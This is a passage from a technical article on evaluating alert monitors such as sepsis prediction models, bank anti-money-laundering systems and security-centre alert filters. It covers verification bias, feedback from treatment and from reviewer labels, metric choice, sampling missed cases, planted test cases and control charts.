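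The closest thing to a precision figure comes from a table of FBI investigations. Across five programmes, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named a subject of an FBI investigation, equal to 0.4% of the year's total. This figure leaves out every other agency, may count some reports twice, and doesn't show whether a report helped. A better estimate may not be possible yet because, according to GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress, the government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across law enforcement agencies. The officials who examine banks can't supply the missing outcomes either, because they aren't allowed to know how agencies use the reports, as Court pointed out.

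### Cases that nobody checked

The monitor in the running example misses 20 real cases, which enter the records only if someone finds them another way. A patient may visibly deteriorate, or a cardholder may dispute a payment, but a careful money launderer gives nobody a reason to look. If none of the 20 is found, the records contain 80 real cases, all flagged, and sensitivity appears to be 100%. If ten are found, it appears to be 89%.

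Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to people whose first test was positive. A study that uses only people with definitive results leaves out most of the sick people the first test missed, so it overestimates that test's sensitivity. It also leaves out most of the healthy people who correctly tested negative, so it underestimates specificity.

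Verification bias can hide a decline completely. In the earlier example of a shifted population, the monitor's sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%. An organisation that checked only alerts would have recorded a sensitivity of 100% both before and after the shift.

Some organisations estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that someone did check, but these estimates can also be wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A researcher can observe whether defendants commit a crime while free only if the judge releases them. The researcher could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age, charge and criminal record, but the judge may have jailed them because of something that isn't in the file.

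Nurses create the same problem when they order tests for an unflagged patient who looks unwell. The patients they test are probably sicker than other unflagged patients whose records look identical. A hospital that applied the tested patients' sepsis rate to the other unflagged patients would overestimate how many cases its monitor missed and underestimate the monitor's sensitivity. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients avoids this, because selection doesn't depend on how sick a patient looks.

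A monitor that learns from selective checks can also steer future checks towards the same places. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis by Ensign and colleagues of a policing model that sent officers to each area in proportion to the crimes discovered there. Officers discover more crime where they patrol more, so even when two areas had only slightly different crime rates, the model eventually sent every officer to the one with the higher rate. A bank that tuned its monitor only to the kinds of laundering it had already reported could narrow its search in the same way.

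### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

When treatment prevents a predicted case of sepsis, the record looks the same as it would after a false alert. If treatment prevents 30 of the 80 flagged cases in the running example, recorded precision falls. Recorded sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 71%, because the records now show only 50 flagged cases alongside the 20 missed ones. If doctors prevented all 80, precision and sensitivity would both appear to be zero.

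Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that judged its monitor only by recorded outcomes might switch it off when it was doing the most good.

Hospital data can rarely confirm that this has happened. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared 86,884 hospital encounters before staff began using a sepsis model with 14,254 afterwards. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, against an estimated 1.82% without the model. The share of patients with recorded sepsis was also lower than in the earlier period. If the alerts prevented some cases, they also lowered the model's recorded precision. But the comparison of sepsis rates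 didn't adjust for differences between the two groups, so the later patients may simply have been healthier.

The problem is smaller where the evidence remains after the response. A stolen password is still stolen after the security team locks the account, and a suspicious transfer stays in the bank's records. But the definition of an incident can reintroduce the problem. The security centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied counted an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so blocking an attack before that point would cause a correct alert to be recorded as false.

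Responses can also make a false alert look true, which inflates recorded precision. Adam and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If doctors trust the prediction and offer only palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will be recorded as correct. Similarly, if a hospital's definition of sepsis counts an order for antibiotics as evidence of infection, a doctor who orders them because of a false alert could help make that alert count as correct.

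Adam and colleagues simulated what happens when a model keeps learning from such records. They used data from 31,269 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death, and started with a threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20%. Whenever the simulated doctors believed a false prediction of death, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to death. They then updated the model with the altered outcomes and reset its threshold to keep the recorded false-positive rate at 20%.

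The false-positive rate kept rising with each update when measured on separate data with correct outcomes. The altered records counted many false alerts as correct, so the threshold could fall further before the recorded false-positive rate reached 20%. The AUROC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients about as well as before. In a related test, a model trained only on the earliest data outperformed one updated every year with altered outcomes, but the updated model was better when the outcomes were correct.

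Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. They got their most severe results by assuming that doctors believe every prediction and that every patient the doctors wrongly give up on dies. When the simulated doctors trusted the model less, the false-positive rate generally rose more slowly.

### Retraining after successful treatment

Prevented cases can also make a retrained model worse. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. One of their models predicted death after admission to intensive care. They assumed that doctors saved 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, retrained the model on the resulting records, and set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

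After one round of retraining, specificity fell from 44% to 27%. The false-positive rate rose from 56% to 73%, so the same number of surviving patients produced about 30% more false alerts. The retraining data included some very sick patients who had survived, but didn't show that the model's own alerts had saved them. The retrained model therefore separated dangerous cases from harmless ones less well, and had to flag more of both to reach 90% sensitivity.

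That was the result of a single round. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when doctors saved 5% of these patients, and to 41% when they saved half. Surprisingly, saving the first 5% lowered specificity more than saving the next 45%. Part of the initial drop may have come from the simulation's assumption that doctors neglected some patients whom the model rated as low risk. As a result, 1% of the patients correctly rated as low risk died, regardless of how many patients doctors saved. The model's error rates also fluctuated widely from one round to the next.

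In the published version of the study, retraining a model once reduced its specificity by a relative 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The study also covers a hospital that uses one model to prevent kidney injury and later builds another to predict death. The later model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some of the deaths that would have been in its training data.

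Corrections for treatment exist, but they have drawbacks or work only partly. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients doctors had treated because of an alert, and tried leaving those patients out of the training data. For the model that predicted death in intensive care, neither method fully restored specificity. Both methods also require the hospital to record which alerts changed a patient's care.

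*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews another approach, the hold-out set, in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes show what happens without the model. In the running example, the hospital could withhold a random tenth of its alerts, about 108 a month, and record outcomes that the alerts had not affected. About eight of the withheld alerts would be real. Those patients would go without a warning that might have helped them, and eight real cases would still be too few for a precise monthly estimate.

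The review also covers methods for detecting the model's influence in ordinary records, including one designed to determine whether the model or something else caused a shift in the data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether acting on predictions changes outcomes. The test involves intervening on a limited number of cases, and an organisation could repeat it as conditions change. After a positive result, a hospital would know that its recorded precision may be misleading, but not what the true precision was.

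### When a dismissal becomes a training label

Many organisations train monitors on their reviewers' decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that researchers commonly build alert filters this way. The filter learns which alerts analysts have dismissed and removes similar ones before anyone sees them.

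Each time a tired or sceptical reviewer dismisses a real alert, the monitor receives a label that marks the case as harmless. The monitor then gives similar cases lower scores, and some drop below the alert threshold. Reviewers never see those cases, so they can't correct the mistake.

Checking a sample of dismissals might not raise any concern. In the running example, the skilled reviewer dismisses about 1,035 alerts a month, and about 95% of those dismissals are right. But real cases are so rare that the other 5% include most of them. The monitor learns from 32 real alerts with the right label and 48 with the wrong one.

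The damage from this depends on which real alerts reviewers dismiss. If they dismissed 60% of every kind, the monitor would underestimate the risk of all real cases by about the same proportion. It would still rank them in roughly the right order, and lowering the alert threshold could recover the missed ones. The damage is greater when reviewers mostly dismiss one kind, such as attacks they seldom see.

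Suppose 50 of the 80 real alerts involve familiar attacks and 30 involve unfamiliar ones, and the false alerts split in the same proportion. The reviewer recognises 28 of the familiar attacks and four of the unfamiliar ones. The organisation then trains a filter on these decisions and suppresses any kind of alert that appears to be real less than 2% of the time.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
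|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,079 | 674 |
| Real cases among them | 80 | 50 |
| Real cases that the reviewer recognises | 32 | 28 |
| Recorded precision | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| True precision | 7.4% | 7.4% |

Before the filter, reviewers recognised only 1% of unfamiliar alerts as real, so the filter removes all 405 of them, including 30 real attacks. Managers see the workload fall and recorded precision rise, each by more than a third. Reviewers recognise only four fewer attacks, a drop that could easily be mistaken for chance. But the monitor's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%, and nobody will get another chance to recognise the unfamiliar attacks.

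Normal tests of a filter can miss this loss. Ndichu and colleagues say that production systems typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of malicious alerts. But a test based on analysts' past decisions counts only the malicious alerts that analysts recognised. A filter that removed all 48 of the real alerts the skilled reviewer dismissed, and kept the other 32, would have a measured miss rate of 0% and a true miss rate of 60%.

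In some systems, a single mistake could affect many more events. In DeepCASE, one of the filters in the survey, analysts label groups of similar event sequences instead of judging each event separately. This cut analysts' workload by about 90% in the reported test, but if an analyst wrongly labels a group harmless, the label applies to every event in it.

The survey supports the first step of this loop, that filters learn from analysts' decisions. It also notes that old labels may be out of date. The later steps follow logically from mistaken labels. They resemble the simulations by Adam and Vaid, but those simulations concern patients whose outcomes changed, not reviewers who overlooked real cases. How often and how quickly the full loop occurs in working security centres is unknown. Organisations that learn of missed attacks from other sources can correct some labels, which would slow the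 loop.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some correct outcomes arrive too late to give a fair picture of recent performance. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo et al., 2018) describes this delay in card payments. Investigators can check only a few of the most suspicious transactions each day, and they record those outcomes quickly. The bank learns about other fraud only when cardholders notice and dispute a payment, and it treats the remaining transactions as genuine once enough time has passed.

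The quick labels therefore come from an unusual group of transactions, those the monitor rated most suspicious. The slow labels cover a much wider range but reflect older patterns of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained separate models on the two groups and combined their scores, so that the many older transactions wouldn't outweigh the investigators' recent findings.

Late outcomes also distort comparisons between months. Suppose the running example's monitor watches card payments, and investigators confirm its 80 true alerts within the month. Cardholders report ten of the 20 missed frauds a month later and the other ten a month after that. Recorded sensitivity for each month then starts at 100%, falls to 89% and settles at 80%. A chart of each month's latest figure always makes the monitor seem to have improved recently, even if nothing has changed.

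Delays in reviewing alerts have the opposite effect on precision. If a team has a backlog and its software counts unopened alerts as false, precision will look worst in the most recent months and rise as reviewers catch up. An organisation can avoid both distortions by comparing months at the same age, for example by using only outcomes recorded within 60 days of each month's end.

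## Which measures show whether a monitor is getting worse

An organisation with sound outcome records can still miss a decline if it tracks the wrong numbers. Accuracy and AUROC, two of the measures developers quote most often, hardly respond to the changes reviewers notice first.

### Why accuracy and AUROC can stay high

When the population shifts in the running example, alerts nearly double, precision halves and missed cases rise from 20 to 25. Accuracy falls only from 98.98% to 97.98%, because almost all cases are harmless.

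AUROC can change just as little. It equals the monitor's sensitivity averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. A team with time for 1,000 reviews a month can't handle a threshold that flags much more than 1% of harmless cases, so about 99% of that average comes from thresholds the team can't use. If the scores of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier model of reviewers' judgement, the shift lowers AUROC from 0.987 to 0.973, a drop that a manager could easily mistake for random variation.

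Lowering the threshold nearly triples the alerts but doesn't affect AUROC, because AUROC depends on the scores and not on the threshold. A falling base rate doesn't affect it either, as long as real and harmless cases each keep their usual range of scores.

AUROC can be higher where precision is lower, even within one group of hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the Epic model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, AUROC was 0.89, and precision was 11.4% at a threshold that flagged 21% of all encounters. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, AUROC was 0.94, and precision was 6.8%.

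### A set of measures to read together

No single measure can replace AUROC, because each alternative misses something. The seven measures below cover the monitor, the reviewers and the queue between them.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per reviewer per day | Alerts raised ÷ (reviewers on duty × days) | Alert log and staff rota |
| Precision, overall and per rule | Real alerts ÷ alerts with a recorded outcome | Outcomes, and the rule behind each alert |
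| Estimated sensitivity | Real alerts ÷ (real alerts + estimated missed cases) | Reviews of a sample of unflagged cases |
| Calibration | Real cases observed ÷ real cases predicted, in each band of scores | Scores that represent probabilities, and outcomes |
| Share reviewed | Alerts opened ÷ alerts raised | Case-management records |
| Time to close | Median time from alert to decision | Times of alerts and decisions |
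| Agreement on double review | Alerts on which two reviewers agree ÷ alerts that both reviewed | Second verdicts from people who haven't seen the first |

**Alerts per reviewer per day** is the easiest measure to collect. If the team in the running example has five reviewers who each work 20 days a month, it has time for ten reviews per person per day. Each reviewer gets 10.8 alerts a day at the original threshold and 30.9 at the lowered one. A manager can lower the figure by capping or muting alerts, without improving anything. The average also hides bursts. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts were most frequent immediately after admission at all four health systems they studied, so the emergency department could still get too many alerts at once even when the daily average is tolerable.

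**Precision** needs a breakdown by rule because the overall figure depends on each rule's share of the alerts. Suppose that in the running example one rule raises 279 alerts, of which 56 are real (20%), and another raises 800, of which 24 are real (3%). If the activity that the weaker rule covers doubles, overall precision falls from 7.4% to 5.5%, although neither rule has become less accurate. Switching off the weaker rule would then raise overall precision to 20% but lose 48 real alerts a month. Reclassifying benign triggers as true alerts would also raise overall precision.

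**Estimated sensitivity** takes the most work, and a small sample can put it far from the true figure.

**Calibration** can reveal a falling base rate that AUROC would miss. If the monitor's scores imply that about 80 of its alerts are real and reviewers confirm only 40, the ratio of confirmed to expected alerts is 0.5. This works only if the scores are probabilities, and many aren't. For example, a score of 60 from the Epic model doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Summary figures for calibration can also mislead when events are rare. Dutta and colleagues reported an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk, but only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a monitor that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller gap, of 0.029. A well-calibrated monitor can also be useless. One that gave every case in the running example a risk of 0.1% would be perfectly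 calibrated but would provide no way to choose which cases to flag.

**Share reviewed** and **time to close** are easy to improve without reviewing alerts any better. Closing old alerts in bulk raises the share reviewed to 100%, and people who barely read an alert can close it in seconds. Time to close also leaves out alerts nobody has closed. A team that always opens the newest alerts might have a median of one day every month while its backlog grows by 2,087 alerts a month. Adding the age of the oldest open alert, or counting every overdue alert as a failure, makes the backlog visible.

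**Agreement** between reviewers is usually high when real alerts are rare, whatever the quality of the reviews. Take two of the skilled reviewers from earlier, who each recognise 40% of real alerts and escalate about 1% of false ones. If they judge the running example's alerts independently, they agree on 94% of them, mostly because both dismiss nearly everything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

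**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Each reviewer escalates about 4% of alerts, so chance alone would produce 92% agreement. Kappa is therefore only about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa can also be high when both reviewers make the same mistakes. An organisation can test for this by comparing the reviewers' verdicts with a set of cases that experts have already judged. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes such a "golden set", which Pinterest uses to check decisions about which content breaks its rules.

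### Combinations of changes and their likely causes

A change in one measure usually has several possible explanations, and the other measures can rule some of them out.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts up, precision steady | More cases to monitor | Whether alerts per 1,000 cases have changed |
| Alerts up, precision down, estimated sensitivity up | A lowered threshold or broader rules | The log of changes to settings |
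| Alerts up, precision down, estimated sensitivity down | Data shift | Which patients, customers or systems produce the extra alerts |
| Alerts up, precision down, with most of the extra alerts from a few rules | Noisy rules, or harmless new software that matches them | Precision per rule |
| Alerts steady, precision down, fewer real cases than predicted in every score band | A falling base rate, or treatment that prevents the predicted cases | Outcomes where nobody acted on the alert |
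| Alerts and precision steady, more real cases just below the threshold | A cap on volume | Whether the threshold rises in busy months |
| Alerts down, precision up, estimated sensitivity down | A filter or muting rule that removes real cases | A sample of the suppressed alerts |
| Precision up suddenly, alerts unchanged | A new definition of a true alert | Old alerts, judged again by the new definition |
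| Share reviewed up, time to close down, fewer escalations | Hurried reviews or bulk closing | A second review of recent dismissals |

The table gives the most likely causes, and two or three may act together. Checking whether anyone has changed the settings is the quickest way to tell a lowered threshold from a shifted population. An organisation without an estimate of sensitivity can't tell from falling alerts and rising precision whether it has removed false alerts or real ones. Some monthly changes will also be due to chance, especially for rules that raise few alerts.

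### Counting by patient or by prediction

All of these measures depend on what the organisation counts. When Tuttle and colleagues counted predictions instead of patients in the 31,951 hospital stays they studied, the Epic model's AUROC and precision were both lower. The model was running silently, so its scores could not have changed anyone's treatment.

In the patient-level evaluation, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who didn't develop it, the highest score of the whole stay. In the prediction-level evaluation, they took the highest score of the previous two hours at every hour from the second hour after admission, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this with a rule that muted a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one.

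| | By patient | By prediction | By prediction, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% | Not reported |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 | Not reported |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance because it uses the time sepsis began to select which score to use. If a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday and again on Thursday, and sepsis begins on Thursday evening, the evaluation doesn't count Monday's false alert. Length of stay also matters. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert about them, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

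Patient-level scoring doesn't always make a model look better, though. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Scoring each stay by its highest value gave about the same AUROC as scoring every hour, roughly 0.67. When the researchers shortened the records of patients without sepsis to match the time other patients had spent in intensive care before sepsis began, the patient-level AUROC rose by 0.08. The longer records had given patients without sepsis more chances of a high score by accident. So the direction of the bias depends on which group has longer records.

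Other evaluations of the Epic model found a much smaller gap.

| Study | AUROC by patient or encounter | AUROC by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 (sepsis within 8 hours) |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.86 (within 4 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues report that another study, of 35,076 emergency department encounters, found a patient-level AUROC of 0.90. One probable reason for the better results is that Wong's four health systems and Mass General Brigham had all tuned or trained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues' averaging method may also have mattered. They calculated AUROC separately for each hour since admission, so the model got no credit for giving higher scores early in a stay, when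 most sepsis begins, as it would if all hours were pooled.

The higher AUROCs did not make the alerts much more usable. Even if an alert counted as correct when sepsis developed within 12 hours instead of four, staff at Wong's four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

The time window for counting an alert as correct can change precision as much as the unit does. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version of the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 31%. Counting only sepsis within six hours of the alert reduced precision to 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

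### Muting and the number of alerts

In the Tufts data, muting reduced AUROC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, which then mute alerts that would have been correct. For example, if a patient's score passes the threshold ten hours before sepsis begins, the study counts that alert as false because sepsis doesn't follow within eight hours. The alert also mutes the monitor until two hours before onset.

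That may overstate the harm to patients. A nurse who examined the patient after the early alert might have watched the patient more closely from then on, and the calculation does not account for this.

In the Berlin study, with the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis, the model raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing a patient's alarms for four hours after one sounded cut this to 0.14 an hour, or about three a day. For patients with sepsis, the rate fell from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour. Muting removed about three quarters of the alarms in both groups, so it reduced the workload without making the remaining alarms more likely to be for a patient with sepsis. Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an eight-hour silence.

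Hospitals can include repeat alerts and muting in their estimates before they switch a monitor on. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026) did this for a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*. Their model predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation. They replayed 6,929 past admissions hour by hour, raised a simulated alert whenever the predicted risk passed a threshold, and then muted alerts about that child for a set period. For each threshold, they plotted the number of alerts per patient per day against the share of emergencies that had an alert in the preceding 24 hours.

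With a 12-hour pause after each alert, the new model needed 0.20 alerts per patient per day to catch 80% of emergencies. In a unit with 100 beds, that is about ten alerts per 12-hour shift, which a charge nurse can compare with the staff available. The existing rule-based tool caught 38% of emergencies with 0.10 alerts per patient per day. The new model caught 66% at that alert rate, and needed only 0.03 alerts per patient per day to catch 38%.

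Much of that difference would not have shown up in the usual measure, the "number needed to alert". This is the number of patients or admissions flagged for each one that has an emergency, which is the inverse of precision. The old tool flagged 9.4 admissions per correct one and the new model flagged 6.0, so by this measure the old tool was only 1.6 times as burdensome. In alerts per patient per day, it was more than three times as burdensome. The two measures differ because the number needed to alert counts an admission once, even if the child sets off a false alert every day for two weeks.

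The counting method also changes how good the new model looks. Mehta and colleagues first tested it on a single randomly chosen moment from each uneventful admission. At 80% sensitivity, the number needed to alert was 1.6 for emergencies two hours away. In the hour-by-hour replay, at the same sensitivity, it was 9.3. Counting every alert raises the figure to roughly 30 per emergency caught, since at 0.20 alerts per patient-day over 60,251 patient-days, the model would have raised about 12,000 alerts and caught about 400 emergencies. These figures come from one hospital's past records, and clinicians who saw the alerts might have changed what happened next.

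### Estimating how many cases the monitor misses

In the running example, 20 real cases lie among the 98,921 that the monitor didn't flag. If the organisation reviews a random sample of 1,000 of these, it should expect to find 0.2 real cases. There is an 82% chance that it finds none and estimates sensitivity at 100%. If it finds one, it would estimate that the monitor missed about 99 real cases, which lowers estimated sensitivity to 45%. A sample of this size can't produce the true figure of 80%. To expect ten real cases, the organisation would have to review nearly 50,000.

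Below-threshold testing makes better use of the same effort. From the earlier example of a lowered threshold, the 2,008 cases just below the line include ten of the 20 missed ones. The organisation could take 800 of its 1,000 reviews from that band and 200 from everything else. It then has to correct for having looked harder in one place, by weighting each real case it finds according to how many unflagged cases it represents:

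**estimated missed cases = sum over bands of (unflagged cases in the band / cases sampled from it) × real cases found**

| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged cases | 2,008 | 96,913 |
| Real cases among them | 10 | 10 |
| Cases sampled | 800 | 200 |
| Real cases expected in the sample | 4 | 0.02 |
| Weight of each real case found | 2.5 | 485 |

The organisation now expects to find four real cases instead of 0.2. It can estimate fairly well how many real cases lie just below the threshold, which also helps it decide whether to lower the threshold. If half of the sampled cases in that band are real, as in the tests that U.S. Bank abandoned, the threshold is almost certainly too high.

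In 98 months out of 100, the sample of 200 still contains none of the ten cases with low scores, and a typical estimate is ten missed cases and a sensitivity of 89%. In the other two months, it contains one, which adds 485 missed cases to the estimate and lowers the apparent sensitivity to about 14%. The method is "unbiased", meaning that it is right on average over many months, but almost every month's figure is too optimistic. A new kind of attack that the monitor scores as harmless would be among the low-scoring cases.

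An organisation can vary the chance of selection case by case instead of using two bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. A post's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views. Every post, even one without a score, has a minimum chance above zero, because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never be selected. Meta also samples more heavily in the parts of its service where people see more violations, but it still needs a very large number of samples to estimate rare kinds of violation precisely.

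The gain depends on how well the scores predict which cases the monitor gets wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares several sampling designs in simulations on six datasets. Stratified sampling divides cases into groups and samples each group in proportion to its size. Importance sampling picks cases with a probability that depends on the score. The paper's own method combines the two by using importance sampling within each group.

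On a set of handwritten digits where the model's error rate was 1%, the combined method with 100 labels had about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling, so random sampling would have needed roughly nine times as many labels to match it. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, while the combined method did 1.65 times better. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone beat the combined method, reducing the error by a factor of 3.4 compared with 2.2. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes importance sampling as generally the more effective of the two basic designs, which fits this last result but not the breast cancer one.

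The tests in the results above estimated overall error rates of about 1% or more, whereas only 0.02% of the running example's unflagged cases are real. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) is closer to the present problem because it estimates sensitivity itself. In its simulation, a model searched notes of conversations with companies for rare paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. But the model's true sensitivity was 95%, so few of the relevant paragraphs can have had very low scores.

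Poorly calibrated scores are a common problem. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that the ideal sampling plan requires knowing the true probability that each case is real. Researchers often use the model's score instead, but models for rare categories tend to be poorly calibrated. The weights still make the estimate correct on average, but it varies more.

Reviewers can spoil a good sample by leaving part of it unread, usually the cases with low scores, which seem the least urgent. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) recommends recalculating the weights from the cases that reviewers actually finished in each score band. That works if the unread cases in a band are no more likely to be real than the finished ones.

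Reviewers may also dismiss the real cases in the sample. Just below the threshold, there are about 200 harmless cases for every real one. A skilled reviewer who knew this and minimised total errors would recognise only about 5% of the real ones. The expected number of real cases found would then fall from four to 0.2, no better than a random sample with perfect reviews. Mixing the sampled cases, unlabelled, with ordinary alerts gives reviewers less reason to assume that the sampled cases are harmless.

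Bank examiners also test transactions on both sides of the threshold to check that a bank has set it properly, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019).

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can measure end-to-end detection without searching for missed cases if it plants cases it knows to be real. It doesn't tell reviewers which cases are planted, and it follows each one through all three steps. If the team in the running example planted 50 cases that resembled its usual ones, the monitor would flag about 40, and reviewers would open 37 of those and recognise 15. That is 30% of the planted cases, which matches the team's true rate of end-to-end detection, and the counts show how many of the other 35 it lost at each step.

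Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, built a tool to test whether security operations centres detect attacks. It assembles an attack from recorded network traffic, changes the addresses to fit the organisation's network and plays the result into the traffic that the centre monitors. It then compares the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack. The researchers borrowed the idea from LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, where scientists inject artificial signals to find out whether they would notice a real one.

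To test the method, the researchers recruited 124 students as analysts at a university's security centre, and most worked in pairs. The students had 50 minutes to find two attacks in recorded traffic. One, modelled on the Mirai malware, set off several alerts. The other exploited a flaw in the Exim mail server and set off one high-priority alert. About half of the 63 groups used the detection software's default rules. For the rest, the researchers had switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules (14%), which flagged things the university allows, such as chat programs. Neither attack triggered any of the disabled rules, so all the groups had the same evidence of the attacks.

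| Groups that reported | Default rules (32 groups) | Fewer rules (31 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| The Mirai attack | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| The Exim attack | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| Both attacks | 1 (3%) | 7 (23%) |
| Neither attack | 14 (44%) | 9 (29%) |

Rosso and colleagues describe groups with fewer rules as about three times as likely to report the Exim attack, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of groups that reported the attack was about twice as high with fewer rules. The difference was statistically significant for Exim but not for Mirai. Removing irrelevant alerts seems to have helped most with the attack that was easiest to overlook. Measures of the monitor alone could not have shown this effect, because the software flagged both attacks equally well under both sets of rules.

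The groups with fewer rules also filed more reports about things other than the planted attacks, 60 compared with 54. This may be because they had more time, or because students earned a bonus for finding an attacker and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. The students also knew that at least one attack was coming. Analysts on an ordinary shift don't know that, so they would probably find fewer attacks.

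Planted cases measure detection only of the kinds of cases someone thought to plant. A security team that replays last year's attacks will learn little about how well it would detect next year's, and a bank's simulated money laundering may be cruder than real laundering. Hospitals can't plant a patient with sepsis, but they can run old records through the monitor. This tests only whether the monitor raises an alert, not whether a nurse would respond. Reviewers can be tested on their own when the evidence is an image. Evans and colleagues, for example, added mammograms with known cancers to a screening service's normal work.

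Planting too many cases also changes the behaviour the organisation wants to measure. The 50 planted cases add about 40 real alerts to the usual 80, which raises precision from 7.4% to 10.7%. A reviewer who adjusted fully to the new rate would recognise 48% of real alerts instead of 40%, and would return to 40% after the test. Planting five cases a month would avoid most of this effect, but the organisation would need ten months to collect as many results.

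## How soon a decline can be detected

A monitor's measured precision varies from month to month even when the monitor hasn't changed, because each month brings a different small set of real cases. People who react to every dip will spend most of their time investigating random variation, but waiting for certainty may let a real decline continue for most of a year. Distinguishing a real decline from chance requires enough alerts with known outcomes, and it takes time to learn those outcomes.

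### How much precision varies by chance

The population shift in the running example cuts precision from 7.4% to 3.6%, a fall of 3.8 percentage points. The standard error gives the typical gap between the precision in a sample of alerts and the monitor's true precision:

**standard error = √(precision × (1 − precision) / number of labelled alerts)**

A labelled alert is one with a recorded outcome. With all 1,079 alerts labelled, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. The fall is nearly five times that, so one month of data is enough to detect it. With 100 alerts labelled, the standard error rises to 2.6 points, and the fall is about 1.5 times that. Even if the monitor had not changed, about one month in eight would have four or fewer real cases among 100 labelled alerts, so a single reading of 4% is weak evidence of a decline.

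A control chart makes this comparison routine. It plots the measure each month against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below its normal level. A point outside the limits is a warning that the monitor may have changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that ordinary variation and variation with a specific cause can both lower a model's performance, and that control charts help hospitals tell them apart.

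With 1,079 labelled alerts, the lower limit is 5.0%, so a reading of 3.6% is well below it. With 100, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart would give no warning even if every alert were false. The team would need about 430 labelled alerts for a 50% chance of a warning in the first month after the fall, and about 730 for a 90% chance.

Three-standard-error limits also produce a false warning once every 370 points on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. That is about one every 31 years on a monthly chart and one a year on a daily chart.

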